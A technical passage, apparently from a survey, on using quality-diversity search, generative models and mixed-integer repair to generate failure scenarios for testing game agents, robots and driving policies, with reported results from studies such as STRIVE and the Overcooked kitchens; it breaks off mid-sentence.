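Rare extremes pose a further problem. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that common generators with normally distributed inputs have light tails, meaning that extreme outputs become very rare very quickly. Moving the latent vector by a distance of 1 changes the output of such a network by at most some constant L. For a fixed direction and a constant C that depends on L, the probability that an output lies at least t from the mean is at most

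2·exp(−t²/C²).

More training data or a larger network can't give the model heavy tails. When Tam and Dunson trained a GAN on daily returns of two stock indices from 2008 to 2024, it reproduced the correlation between the indices but not the extreme returns.

The theorem concerns random sampling, but a search can deliberately choose unlikely latent vectors. To produce an output at distance t from an ordinary one, however, the search must move the latent vector by at least t/L. Adding a penalty or confining the search to a sphere restricts such moves, so these remedies for drift can prevent the search from finding rare but real scenarios.

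### Tests that can reveal a blind spot

A tester can keep some real incidents out of the training data and check whether the model can produce them. The split should remove whole types of incident, since a random split leaves similar ones in the training set. In *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on simple two-dimensional shapes, leaving out particular ranges of size and rotation. The VAEs reconstructed the training shapes most accurately, missing shapes between the training examples less accurately, and shapes beyond the range of the examples least accurately.

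For a known failure x, reconstruction means searching for the latent vector z whose output G(z) is closest to x. A large remaining error may mean that the generator can't produce x, or only that the optimiser failed. Bau and colleagues checked their method on images the generator had produced, for which an exact solution exists, and recovered them almost exactly. They also inverted only the later layers of the network, because the whole generator can't produce anything that these layers can't.

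A search may miss a scenario even if the model can reconstruct it with little error. Bodin and colleagues found many latent vectors that reproduced an image well but were extremely unlikely as samples from a normal distribution, so a search restricted to typical vectors might never reach them. A tester should also run the agent in the reconstructed scenario, because even a small error, such as an obstacle shifted by a few centimetres, may remove the failure.

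To find gaps that known failures don't reveal, a tester can run a second search over the raw parameters and look for failures that the latent search missed. Hagg and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on shapes drawn from 16 parameters, with symmetry as the objective. Each search kept 512 shapes, and the VAE had 8, 16 or 32 latent dimensions. In ten runs per setting, the raw search produced significantly more diverse shapes, while the latent search produced more symmetrical ones. Retraining the VAE on the raw search's results reduced the difference in diversity but didn't eliminate it.

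Hagg and colleagues therefore recommend searching the raw parameters whenever they are available and using the VAE to measure similarity. Their task suits this advice because every setting of its 16 parameters gives a connected shape, whereas most settings of a kitchen's raw parameters would give nonsense. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that hand-designed parameters also limit which failures a search can discover. In the kitchen example, a search could vary the angle of the dishwasher door only if someone had included that angle as a parameter.

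### Generated traffic

Traffic research has tested these ideas, though without archive searches. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* introduced STRIVE, which keeps the first two seconds of a recorded scene and changes the latent vectors of the other vehicles for the next six. It tries to make one of those vehicles collide with the tested car and penalises latent vectors that are unlikely under the traffic model.

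The training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty on implausible motion made collisions hard to produce. STRIVE cuts the penalty weight by a factor of up to 200 for the vehicle closest to colliding, while a formula for vehicle motion keeps that vehicle's path physically possible. STRIVE then runs a second optimisation to find a path on which the tested car could have avoided the crash, and it found one for 86.8% of the collisions with a rule-based planner.

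STRIVE compares its latent search with a search over one vehicle's raw accelerations, using 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision with a car that replayed its recorded path. STRIVE's attacker accelerated at an average of 0.98 m/s², against 2.00 for the raw search, and stayed closer to recorded paths (0.72 metres from the nearest one, against 0.97). A solution existed for 83.5% of its collisions, against 73.4%. STRIVE also did better on the likelihood of the latent vectors, but it optimises a version of that metric. The comparison includes only scenes in which both methods succeeded, so it can't reveal collisions that the latent search missed.

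Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, try to learn dangerous driving from examples. They found about 500 real scenes with abrupt cut-ins or hard braking and added about 10,000 simulated ones. They trained a VAE on ordinary and dangerous scenes, then trained a flow model to turn the latent vectors of ordinary scenes into those of dangerous ones. Stopping the flow early gives milder scenes.

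The evaluation used a held-out fifth of the real dangerous scenes. A near miss is a scene whose minimum time to collision is below 3 seconds. Displacement error is the distance from the recorded paths. Divergence compares the distributions of acceleration and is zero when they are identical. The STRIVE version in the table uses the same VAE as the flow method.

| Method | Near misses | Vehicles colliding | Displacement error | Acceleration divergence |
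|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 | 0.101 |
| VAE trained on dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 | 0.136 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 | 0.151 |
| Flow method | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 | 0.131 |

The flow method produced the most near misses and came closer to the recorded driving than STRIVE did on most metrics. STRIVE did better on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the plain VAE did better than the flow method on every realism metric. The near-miss figures also seem inconsistent, because Gong and colleagues report a median smallest time to collision of 2.9 seconds for the plain VAE, which would make at least half of its scenes near misses, not the reported 22.9%.

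The real dangerous scenes contain no collisions, so Gong and colleagues treat a low collision rate as a sign of realism. This standard penalizes STRIVE for generating collisions, which it was designed to do, and the data can't be used to check whether those collisions resemble real ones. The flow method also doesn't target the weaknesses of a particular planner, a limitation that Do and colleagues see in learned traffic simulators generally.

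### Impossible scenarios against missed failures

People usually answer worries about blind spots by arguing that an unconstrained search wastes simulations on impossible scenarios. This argument is strong for Mario levels and whole kitchens, but the waste was modest in the STRIVE comparison. At the measured rates, the raw search would need about 14% more collisions to obtain the same number of avoidable ones. Speed was a bigger obstacle. Against a planner that reacts to traffic, the raw search would have been about 40 times slower because it had to estimate gradients from extra simulations. Hard constraints can also exclude invalid scenarios without requiring the rest to resemble recorded data.

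An impossible scenario wastes a simulation and perhaps a few minutes of someone's time, but a replay usually exposes it. A failure that the generator can't produce leaves no trace in the archive, and the first sign of it may be an accident. When evaluations are limited, it therefore makes sense to use most of them in the latent space but reserve some for raw parameters. If a tester uses 2,000 of 10,000 evaluations on raw parameters and only one in twenty gives a sensible scene, that still leaves 100 scenes for finding gaps in what the generator can produce.

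The generative model can help to sort those scenes. Hagg and colleagues use a shape's reconstruction error to estimate how far it is from what the VAE can produce. A tester could make this error one of the measures of the raw search, so that unusual failures get their own cells instead of competing with ordinary ones. A person would still have to check the cells with the largest errors, because they would hold both nonsense scenes and realistic failures that the model cannot produce.

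## Repairing invalid scenarios with mixed-integer programming

Searches over latent vectors and over raw parameters both produce scenarios that break hard rules, such as a game level with two players where the game allows one, a key behind a solid wall, or a pot that overlaps a pan. A generator typically picks each tile by that tile's own score, and its training doesn't check the rules of the game. One wall tile in a corridor hardly changes the look of a level, but it can cut off the exit. A search over raw parameters draws object positions independently, so objects overlap.

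Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, trained a GAN on 50 human-made levels of a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*. Only 24.3% of the levels it generated were playable. The others were unplayable mainly because they had the wrong number of players, doors or keys.

A tester could discard invalid scenarios and redraw. At the Zelda rate, this takes about four draws per playable level, which takes little compute because the check runs before any simulation. But if scenarios must satisfy ten independent rules that each hold 80% of the time, only 11% are valid. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial on the optimiser CMA-ME uses, describes redrawing as sufficient when the best solution is not too close to the invalid region. However, failures may well lie close to it, with objects as near to each other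 as the rules permit.

Another option is to make validity the objective, as the Mario search did by rewarding levels the agent could finish. The drawbacks, according to Nikolaidis, are that the tester may want to score something else, such as how badly the agent performs, and that the search still evaluates many invalid scenarios. His group uses an approach called generate-then-repair, which lets the search generate any scenario and corrects each one before simulating it.

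### The repair problem for a tile level

Linear programming finds values for a set of variables that minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to limits on other weighted sums. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can represent a decision, such as whether a tile is a wall.

A solver typically starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower bound on the minimum objective value. If a variable that must be 0 or 1 is 0.4 in the result, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It drops any version whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far. Given enough time, it finds an optimal solution or proves that none exists, but the number of versions can grow exponentially.

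For a tile level, let x(v, o) be 1 if tile v holds an object of type o, and 0 otherwise. Zelda has eight types: wall, empty space, key, door, player and three kinds of enemy. Each tile holds exactly one type, so for every tile v

Σ_o x(v, o) = 1.

Object counts are sums over tiles. The level needs exactly one player,

Σ_v x(v, player) = 1,

and the same holds for the key and the door. Zhang and colleagues also require walls around the edge and limit the share of enemies. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) uses a count in the same way: the search may propose any number of shelves, and the repair step restores the required number.

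Reachability takes more work, because "there is a path" is not a sum. The program treats it as a flow of water. The player's tile is a source, and the key and the door each absorb one unit. Let g(u, v) be the flow from tile u to its neighbour v, s(v) the supply at tile v, and |V| the number of tiles. Flows and supplies are non-negative whole numbers that satisfy

s(v) ≤ |V|·x(v, player),

s(v) + (flow into v) = x(v, key) + x(v, door) + (flow out of v),

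g(u, v) ≤ |V|·(1 − x(u, wall) − x(u, door)).

Only the player's tile can supply water, no water appears or disappears elsewhere, and nothing flows out of a wall or a door. If walls or the door separate the player from the key, the key's unit of water can't reach it, so the solver has to change the layout.

The solver then looks for the valid level that takes the least editing. For each object type, a second flow network matches the objects in the proposed level to those in the repaired one. Moving an object by one tile costs 1 and deleting it costs 10. Additions have no cost of their own, because a new object always displaces an old one. The solver minimises

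10 × (objects deleted) + 1 × (tiles moved),

summed over all types.

Minimizing the number of changed tiles would be simpler, but it can delete objects that could have been moved instead. Suppose an enemy stands in a gap in the outer wall, next to a wall tile. Replacing the enemy with a wall changes one tile, while swapping it with the neighboring wall tile changes two, so minimizing changed tiles deletes the enemy. The edit cost is 10 for the deletion and 2 for the swap, so minimizing it keeps the enemy in the level.

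### What repair did for Zelda levels

Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 levels and compared them with two alternatives. For the first, they drew tiles at random, in the same proportions as in the human-made levels, and repaired the resulting levels. The second was CESAGAN, an earlier generator that adds its own playable levels to its training data. The CESAGAN figures come from its original paper.

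| Method | Playable | Duplicates | Playable and unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 24.3% | 46.9% | 12.9% |
| CESAGAN | 58% | 37.6% | not reported |
| Random tiles, repaired | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GAN, repaired | 100% | 14.9% | 85.1% |

The 100% figure follows from the method, since the solver enforces the rules that define playability. Zhang and colleagues note that a level that satisfies these rules may still be too hard to play.

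Repair also preserved variety that discarding unplayable levels would have lost. The GAN levels that were playable without repair covered only a small part of what the generator had learned. The frequencies of small tile patterns in these levels diverged from those in the human-made levels by 0.272, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.108 for an equally large sample of repaired levels.

Random tiles score perfectly in the table, so the reason to use a GAN is style. Human designers place the key far from the door, with an average shortest path of 12.5 tiles. The average was 8.6 for repaired GAN levels and 7.8 for repaired random levels, so on this measure the GAN recovered only a small part of the human style. Zhang and colleagues raised the average to 10.1 by training the GAN with a simplified repair step that included only the count rules. Training took 55 hours, and 747 of 1,000 levels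 were playable and unique.

### Continuous scenes and the left-right choice

Objects on a table have continuous coordinates, so the natural cost is how far the repair moves them. Suppose the search puts a cup at 0.30 m and a jar at 0.34 m on a shelf where positions run from 0 to 0.36 m, and the two must stand at least 0.10 m apart. The repair minimises

(x₁ − 0.30)² + (x₂ − 0.34)².

If the cup stays on the left, the gap has to grow by 0.06 m. Splitting this equally would put the cup at 0.27 m and the jar at 0.37 m, but the shelf ends at 0.36 m. The jar therefore moves to 0.36 m and the cup to 0.26 m, giving a sum of squared displacements of 0.04² + 0.02² = 0.0020. With the cup on the right, the best positions are 0.36 m for the cup and 0.26 m for the jar, which give a larger sum of 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.0100, so the solver keeps the cup on the left.

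Linear constraints alone can't express this choice. Both arrangements are valid, but the point halfway between them puts both objects at 0.31 m, and any set of linear constraints that allows two points also allows everything between them. A binary variable b solves the problem:

x₁ + 0.10 ≤ x₂ + M·(1 − b),

x₂ + 0.10 ≤ x₁ + M·b.

M is a number large enough to switch off a constraint, here 0.46. When b = 1, the first line forces the cup to stand on the left and the second has no effect. When b = 0, the second line applies and the first has no effect.

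Bhatt and colleagues use such a program for a task in which a person and a robot arm work on the same three boxes. Each pair of boxes on a table needs four binary variables (left, right, above, below), at least one of which must be 1. Other binary variables record which rectangular part of the table each box occupies. The program minimizes the sum of squared displacements, so its objective is quadratic, but its constraints are linear.

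### What repair does to the search

All the proposals in this table lead to the same repaired shelf, with the cup at 0.26 m and the jar at 0.36 m.

| Proposed cup and jar | Sum of squared displacements |
|---|---|
| 0.26 m, 0.36 m | 0 |
| 0.30 m, 0.34 m | 0.0020 |
| 0.30 m, 0.50 m | 0.0212 |
| 0.40 m, 0.90 m | 0.3112 |

The same happens to any proposal that has the cup at 0.26 m or beyond, the jar further right, and positions that add up to at least 0.62 m. In a deterministic simulator, all of these proposals get the same objective and measures, which gives an emitter in this region no signal to move back towards the shelf. It can drift outwards while it keeps simulating the same scenario. Repaired objects also cluster at the boundaries, because the nearest valid position for an object outside the workspace is on its edge.

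Repair can also turn a small change in the proposed scenario into a large change in the repaired one. If the proposal puts the cup at 0.200 m and the jar at 0.201 m, repair moves the cup to 0.1505 m. Swapping the two proposed positions shifts each object by only one millimetre, but repair then moves the cup to 0.2505 m. The emitter may therefore receive very different results for nearly identical proposals.

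Repair rarely collapsed different Zelda levels into the same level. The GAN had already produced 77% of the duplicates, so repair turned only about 3% of all levels into duplicates. In one case, two levels were missing different tiles of the outer wall, and filling the gaps made them identical.

Another problem is that CMA-ES receives a score for a scenario it did not propose. Hansen advises against fixing this by replacing the proposal with the repaired scenario before the update, because CMA-ES assumes that its samples come from its own Gaussian, and repaired samples may not follow that distribution. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) recalculates each sample's step from the repaired point, which keeps the update consistent. However, if repair moves a whole generation to one point, all the steps are identical and the covariance is updated along only one direction.

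In a latent search, the replacement is usually impossible because nobody knows which latent vector would produce the repaired level. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) therefore updates the emitter with the vector that the emitter proposed.

### Subtracting the cost of repair

Hansen's alternative is to evaluate the repaired point, add a penalty for its distance from the proposal, and then discard the repaired point. Zhao and colleagues do much the same in Q-DEG, as do Bhatt and colleagues, whose search maximises

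f(repaired scenario) − cost of repair.

In the shelf example, the four proposals now have different scores, and the valid one ranks first. If positions are in metres, the penalty is tiny compared with a completion time of up to 100 seconds, but CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so any difference breaks a tie. The penalty does not keep objects away from the edge of the shelf, since proposing that position directly is not penalized.

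The penalised score could still discard a severe failure in favour of a milder one that needed less repair. Bhatt and colleagues therefore keep two archives. The training archive uses the penalised score and guides the search, while the final archive keeps the scenarios with the highest unpenalised objective.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it in one version of the three-box task and running each algorithm ten times. CMA-MAE reached a significantly lower QD-score without the penalty (t = −7.08, p < 0.001). MAP-Elites did about equally well with or without it, which they attribute to its mutations not following the objective. Their two methods that search on a learned surrogate model completed no runs without the penalty, because the search exploited the model's errors at extreme parameter values until numerical errors stopped it. The experiment covers only one task with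 six scenario parameters, but it tests an actual failure search. The difference between CMA-MAE and MAP-Elites fits the explanation that repair misleads adaptive emitters specifically.

Unlike in the shelf example, the penalty can be unavoidable for generated layouts. The generator may be unable to produce the repaired layout itself, in which case every proposal that leads to that scenario is penalized.

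If the penalty for repairs is too weak, the solver can also end up placing objects that the generator should have placed. *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) searched for small networks that generate efficient warehouse and factory layouts, rather than for failures. The search rewarded similarity between the proposed and repaired layouts, and for factories it gave workstations five times the weight of other tiles. The best factory generator still placed no workstations, and the solver added them at random.

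The reward did help when the warehouse generators produced layouts about nine times as large as those in the search. In the setting where robots visited all workstations equally often, 90% of the simulations with the highest reward weight ran without congestion, while every simulation with a low weight or none became congested.

### Solver time and simulation time

Repair is worthwhile when it takes less time than the simulations it saves. The Zelda program has 6,858 variables, and the solver took 0.13 seconds per level on average. *Pac-Man* levels, which are larger and must have no dead ends, took 3.22 seconds. Both times are short compared with the 12 seconds of computing per joystick scenario and the couple of minutes for each of Bhatt and colleagues' simulations of the three-box task.

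Larger layouts or more complicated movement can make repair much slower. In the warehouse and factory study, repairing a layout of 36 by 33 tiles took between 2 and 14 seconds, but repairing one of about 100 by 100 tiles took between 20 seconds and more than four hours. The search therefore ran on small layouts, and each large layout needed only one repair at the end.

Bazzaz and Cooper (2024), in *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI*, repaired Mario levels of only 14 by 18 tiles, in which the player can jump. Although the median repair changed one tile, the average repair took 1,523 seconds, excluding levels the solvers failed to finish within 4,000 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 repairs would take about 176 days of computing. Their solvers and encoding differ from those of the Zelda study, so jumping may not explain the whole gap.

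To speed up the solver, Bazzaz and Cooper trained a neural network to recognise unsolvable levels and identified the tiles that most influenced its classification. They then set the penalty for changing a tile to 1 in the largest area of these tiles and 10 everywhere else. The median time for Mario levels fell from 1,162 to about 723 seconds. This is still far too slow to repair every proposal, so a search with such levels would need a short time limit and would have to reject any level the solver can't repair in time.

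### Rules that do not fit into linear constraints

Many logical rules can be encoded in the program with the right formulation. For example, a rule that the player must pass through one door to reach another becomes a condition on cuts in the flow network. Physical rules are harder to encode. Whether a robot arm can lift a full pot at a certain distance depends on the arm's joint angles and torques, which are not linear in the pot's position.

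Testers can replace such a rule with a linear approximation. Bhatt and colleagues treat objects as rectangles aligned with the table, and the Zelda study suggests a maximum distance between platforms for games with jumping. A strict approximation excludes some valid scenarios, possibly including real failures, while a loose one lets invalid scenarios reach the simulator.

Even a correct geometric rule doesn't guarantee a valid simulation. In Bhatt and colleagues' task, the real arm could reach some box positions that the simulated arm could not, because the file describing the robot contained small errors. The search exploited these positions as failures until the researchers corrected the file.

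## From generating game levels to testing agents

Researchers first developed latent space illumination and repair to make game levels. Game developers have generated levels by algorithm since *Rogue* in 1980, a practice called procedural content generation. Players expect each generated level to be playable and to differ from the last. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) argues that quality-diversity algorithms suit this task because a single run returns many good levels that differ in chosen ways.

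One surveyed system evolved short *Super Mario Bros.* scenes and used an A* agent to check that each could be finished. In every cell, the algorithm kept a group of playable scenes, ranked from simplest to most complex, and a group of unplayable ones. It evolved the unplayable scenes towards playability, since a nearly playable scene can lead to a playable one.

When generating levels, the designer assumes that the agent plays well and uses its result to judge the level. Gravina and colleagues also propose, as future work, using varied levels to diagnose game-playing agents, including levels that are known to be playable but that the agent can't beat.

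### What changes when the agent is under test

Suppose an agent gets 30% of the way through a level. A designer who wants playable levels would score the level f = 0.3, as in the Mario search by Fontaine and colleagues. To search for failures instead, a tester can use f = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The archive and the emitters work the same way with either score.

However, the change of sign makes selection collect unsolvable levels instead of removing them. If a wall blocks the exit, the designer's score for the level is correctly low, and any playable level in the same cell will replace it. The tester's score for the same level is high, even though the agent did nothing wrong. A level that is blocked at the start scores 1, and no solvable level can replace it.

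The opposite mistake is for the agent to miss a jump that a better player would make. The designer then loses a good level, but the tester has found an agent failure, which is the goal of the search.

Designers usually choose measures that players will notice, such as symmetry or the number of enemies, but testers need measures that separate different causes of failure, so they often have to measure behaviour. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates scenes for industrial robots, describes the difficulty as finding variations that change what a robot policy must do, not only how a scene looks.

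Testing agents also changes who judges the result. Players ultimately judge a game level, and the agent only stands in for them. An agent under test can't decide whether it should have passed, so the tester needs another solver, an explicit rule or a person to decide.

### Kitchens that make a team fail

Fontaine and colleagues combined these pieces in a 2021 study of human-robot coordination. The study uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated person and a robot have 100 time steps to deliver two onion soups. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 10 steps, fetch a dish and carry the soup to the serving counter.

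A kitchen has 15 by 10 tiles of eight types, which allows about 10¹³⁵ layouts. Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN with 32-dimensional latent vectors on 77 kitchens based on levels from the commercial games, plus mirrored copies. A mixed-integer program then repaired every generated kitchen. Each repaired kitchen had to contain one person, one robot, and one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving counters, and the person needed a clear path to the robot and to each of these objects. CMA-ME searched the latent vectors with five improvement emitters and 10,000 evaluations per experiment.

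The score ranks teams by the number of soups delivered, then by how early the second soup arrives, then by how early the first does. A team that delivers soups at steps 20 and 60 gets 24,080, which represents two soups, 40 steps left after the second and 80 left after the first. The program then rescales the score to between 0 and 1.

All the agents used planning or fixed rules rather than learned behaviour. In one experiment, both cooks followed a joint plan computed in advance. In the others, the robot had to infer what the simulated person was doing. It kept a probability for each subtask the person might be pursuing, updated it from the person's movements, and chose its own subtask by expected cost. The person always took the most urgent subtask and ignored the robot. If the two blocked each other, both moved at random until they were free. Because of these moves, the researchers simulated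 each kitchen 50 times and used the median results.

Three of the four experiments looked for kitchens in which the team did well. Two of these measured how the cooks shared the work by subtracting the person's counts of onions, plates and soups from the robot's. With the joint plan, one cook did everything when all the equipment lay along a narrow corridor, and the cooks shared the work equally when both could reach the equipment easily.

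The remaining experiment searched for failures, with the same workload measures. Minimising the team's score would have favoured kitchens where everything is far apart, which is hardly the robot's fault. Fontaine and colleagues therefore simulated a second robot that always knew the person's current subtask, and maximised

f = (score with the informed robot) − (score with the tested robot).

If neither team delivers a soup, the difference is zero. If the informed team scores 24,080 and the tested team delivers nothing, the difference is 24,080 before rescaling.

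In one kitchen the search found, the person picks up an onion just as the robot puts the third onion into the only available pot. The person has nowhere to put the onion, so they wait at the pot and block the robot. In another kitchen, the two get stuck in a corridor, and the random moves take the person a step back towards the onion dispenser. The robot wrongly infers that the person wants an onion rather than a dish, so it doesn't move out of the way.

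The second case exposes a weakness in how the robot interprets movement, but the first is mainly a fault in the simulated person, whose rules did not cover holding an onion with no free pot. A real cook would probably step aside. So even in a game with exact rules, a search can find flaws in the test setup instead of the system being tested.

### Team fluency and the study with people

The third search for kitchens with good teamwork sorted them by team fluency, meaning how well the cooks' actions fit together. It measured fluency by the share of time both cooks were active and the number of steps they spent stuck. Kitchens with two accessible pots and two onion dispensers had high fluency. In kitchens with long corridors, one cook often had to wait for the other to come out.

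The generator and the repair step accounted for much of this variety. In one comparison on the fluency measures, random latent vectors with repair filled 563 cells and CMA-ME filled 624. The difference was statistically significant over five runs of each method, and the extra kitchens from CMA-ME included narrow corridors with dead ends. A MAP-Elites search that changed tiles directly and used the same repair step produced solvable kitchens with empty rooms and little of the symmetry of human designs.

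Fontaine and colleagues also checked whether the kitchens would keep their places in the archive if the person behaved less predictably. For the failure archive, the rank correlation between old and new workload measures was 0.76 to 0.85 when they repeated the simulations unchanged, 0.50 to 0.72 when the person acted at random 10% of the time, and 0.11 to 0.39 when the person did so 50% of the time. The archive is thus a fair guide to people who behave much like the model, but not to very erratic ones.

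They then asked 27 participants to play with the robot over the internet in 12 of the generated kitchens. In simulation, three of these kitchens had an even workload, three an uneven one, three high fluency and three low fluency. The differences between the two players in onions and soups handled were significantly larger in the "uneven" kitchens, but the difference in plates was not. Players spent significantly more of the time active at once in the "high fluency" kitchens.

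Time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. The simulated person never did so deliberately, which suggests that the search overestimated deadlocks. The study supports the claim that a kitchen's layout changes how people and robots share work, but it did not measure how often the failures found in simulation recur with people.

### Physical robots and learned policies

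The same group applied the method to continuous scenes with robot arms. Bhatt and colleagues studied a task with three boxes, in which a person attaches labels while a robot stamps. Nikolaidis describes a failure in which the person moves too fast for the robot to infer the person's goal, so both head for the same box. In another, the robot infers the goal correctly, but the layout drives its arm towards its joint limits and it has to replan. One measure was the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong goal, which places the two failures in different parts of the archive.

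Other researchers tested learned policies. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used CMA-ME to search for football situations in which TiZero, a trained team of agents, played badly. The objective was regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of what better play would achieve. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the search exposed poor finishing and a misunderstanding of the offside rule. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) framed testing learned policies in general as a quality-diversity problem.

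*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) applied CMA-MAE to walking robots. Sixty-four numbers describe the bumps and hollows of each terrain. The measures record how the robot's penalties divide between steering errors, hard footfalls and stumbles, and whether its body hits the ground, so the archive sorts terrains by how the robot fails. In one elite, the two-legged Cassie robot veers to one side on platforms of a particular width, a fault that tests on hand-made terrain could easily have missed.

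The archive and the emitters carried over from generating levels to testing agents with few changes, but repair did so only in part, because many physical rules can't be written as linear constraints. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues didn't use repair and don't guarantee that the robot can cross their terrains.

Speed depends on the simulator. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents in a fast version of Overcooked at 10 million steps per minute on one graphics processor. The 2021 failure search needed up to 50 million steps per robot, which would take five minutes at that rate. Each of the 2021 experiments took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors, including planning and repair. Physics simulation can also be fast. The Cassie search ran four million episodes in about eight hours on two graphics processors. A detailed driving simulator is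 much slower.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave each of six methods 12 hours to find crashes of a two-legged walker and of a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The table shows five-run averages for three of the methods. MDPFuzz is a lightweight mutation method that keeps no archive of varied failures.

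| Method | Walker, tests run | Walker, distinct crashes | Driving, tests run | Driving, distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |

On the walker, the quality-diversity search found crashes in 5.6% of its tests, three times the rate of random testing, but it ran so few tests that it found fewer crashes overall. In the driving simulator, each test took about 20 seconds, so the search's own computation mattered less. The search found more crashes than random testing there, but this lead is uncertain because its crash count had a standard deviation of 68% of the mean. It also did not clearly find more varied crashes. Its walker crashes fell into 16.4 groups of similar behaviour on average, compared with 15.8 for random testing, and its driving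 crashes fell into 4.2, compared with 6.2.

A game is also its own simulator, so an agent that fails in the simulator fails in the game. A physics simulator only approximates the world, however fast the hardware, and its errors can cause failures of their own, as the faulty robot description did in the three-box task. Bhatt and colleagues therefore reproduced some of the failures they found with a real robot. Zhao and colleagues also ran trials on a real arm, but to compare retrained models, not to check whether the generated environments cause failures outside the simulator.

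### Tests that no agent could pass

If no agent could pass a test, failing it reveals nothing about the agent under test. Testers can exclude such tests in several ways, but each method is fallible.

One approach is to build only solvable scenarios. The fast version of Overcooked places essential objects in reachable areas, and the 2021 study relies on repair. But reachability doesn't guarantee that the cooks can finish two soups in 100 steps. It also doesn't guarantee that both cooks can reach everything, because one cook can block the other from the equipment if the free floor forms a single line. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge this exception but found their constraint sufficient in practice for large kitchens.

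*LegoEnv* (2026), which generates tasks for software agents that use tools, requires stronger proof. Each task has a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that must pass all the task's checks. Every check for a required change must fail before the solution runs, and must fail again if some step is left out. This rules out impossible tasks and checks that always pass, but a check can still require more than the request specified. For a robot, a comparable proof would be a recorded successful run in the same scene.

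Explicit rules are cheaper. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if the tested car at any instant had 5 metres of free space to the side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

v²/(2·6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, this is about 16 metres. The rule allows no reaction time. It also counts a crash as avoidable if the road was clear earlier in the run, even if another car then cut in too late for anyone to brake. The paper itself treats the result as weak evidence. How often the problem arises depends on the generator. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) discarded 141 of 3,730 simulation runs because the collision was unavoidable, but a search that maximises failure would probably produce a larger share.

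A reference solver tests directly whether a scenario can be solved. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a separately trained, more robust policy completed the same scenario. This excludes impossible scenarios, but it also excludes failures caused by real weaknesses that the two policies share. Their reference policy for driving failed in 2.5% of random scenarios and may well fail more often in the difficult ones that a search selects. The choice of reference can also determine the result. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated share of preventable collisions depends strongly on which model of a skilled driver the tester uses.

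A reference agent can also have too much information. The informed robot in the kitchens had access to the person's subtask, which no real robot could observe directly. A large gap between the two robots may therefore mean either that the tested robot reasoned badly or that no robot could have inferred the subtask in time. A reference agent that receives the same observations as the tested agent would avoid this ambiguity.

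Zhao and colleagues give an environment a score of zero when all four rollouts fail. This rule requires no second agent, since one success proves that the task is possible, at least in the simulator. However, a model that succeeds 10% of the time in an environment has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing all four rollouts, so the rule rejects about two thirds of such environments. If the agent and the simulator are deterministic, as in the joystick study, every failure repeats, and the rule would reject every environment in which the agent fails.

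The terrain study does almost the opposite and rewards consistent failure. It simulates each terrain 20 times and subtracts the spread of the penalties from the objective, which makes the failures reproducible but can also favour impossible terrains. Retraining the controller partly checks for this. On generated terrains held out from training, a Cassie controller retrained partly on other generated terrains succeeded in 95.7% of episodes, compared with 74.3% for one retrained only on hand-made terrains. But an episode counted as a success as long as the robot's body hit nothing, so a robot standing safely in front of an obstacle would also pass.

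For most failure searches, a reference solver with the same information as the tested agent seems the best way to check that a scenario is solvable, where such a solver exists. An impossible scenario that enters the archive can keep real failures out of its cell. Running the reference solver only on failures that are about to enter the archive prevents this without doubling the number of simulations. If the solver fails too, the tester can store the scenario separately for a person or a stronger solver to examine, since two failures don't prove that the task is impossible.

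## Gaussian-process models for very small simulation budgets

Checking failures with a reference solver adds simulations to a search that may be limited to a few hundred. One way to save simulations is to try thousands of scenarios on a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator, and simulate only the most promising ones. With so little data, the surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, because it gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

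### A prediction with an uncertainty

A Gaussian process treats the objective as a random function in which scenarios with similar parameters tend to have similar scores. A kernel k(θ, θ′) sets how strongly two scores are correlated. A common choice is

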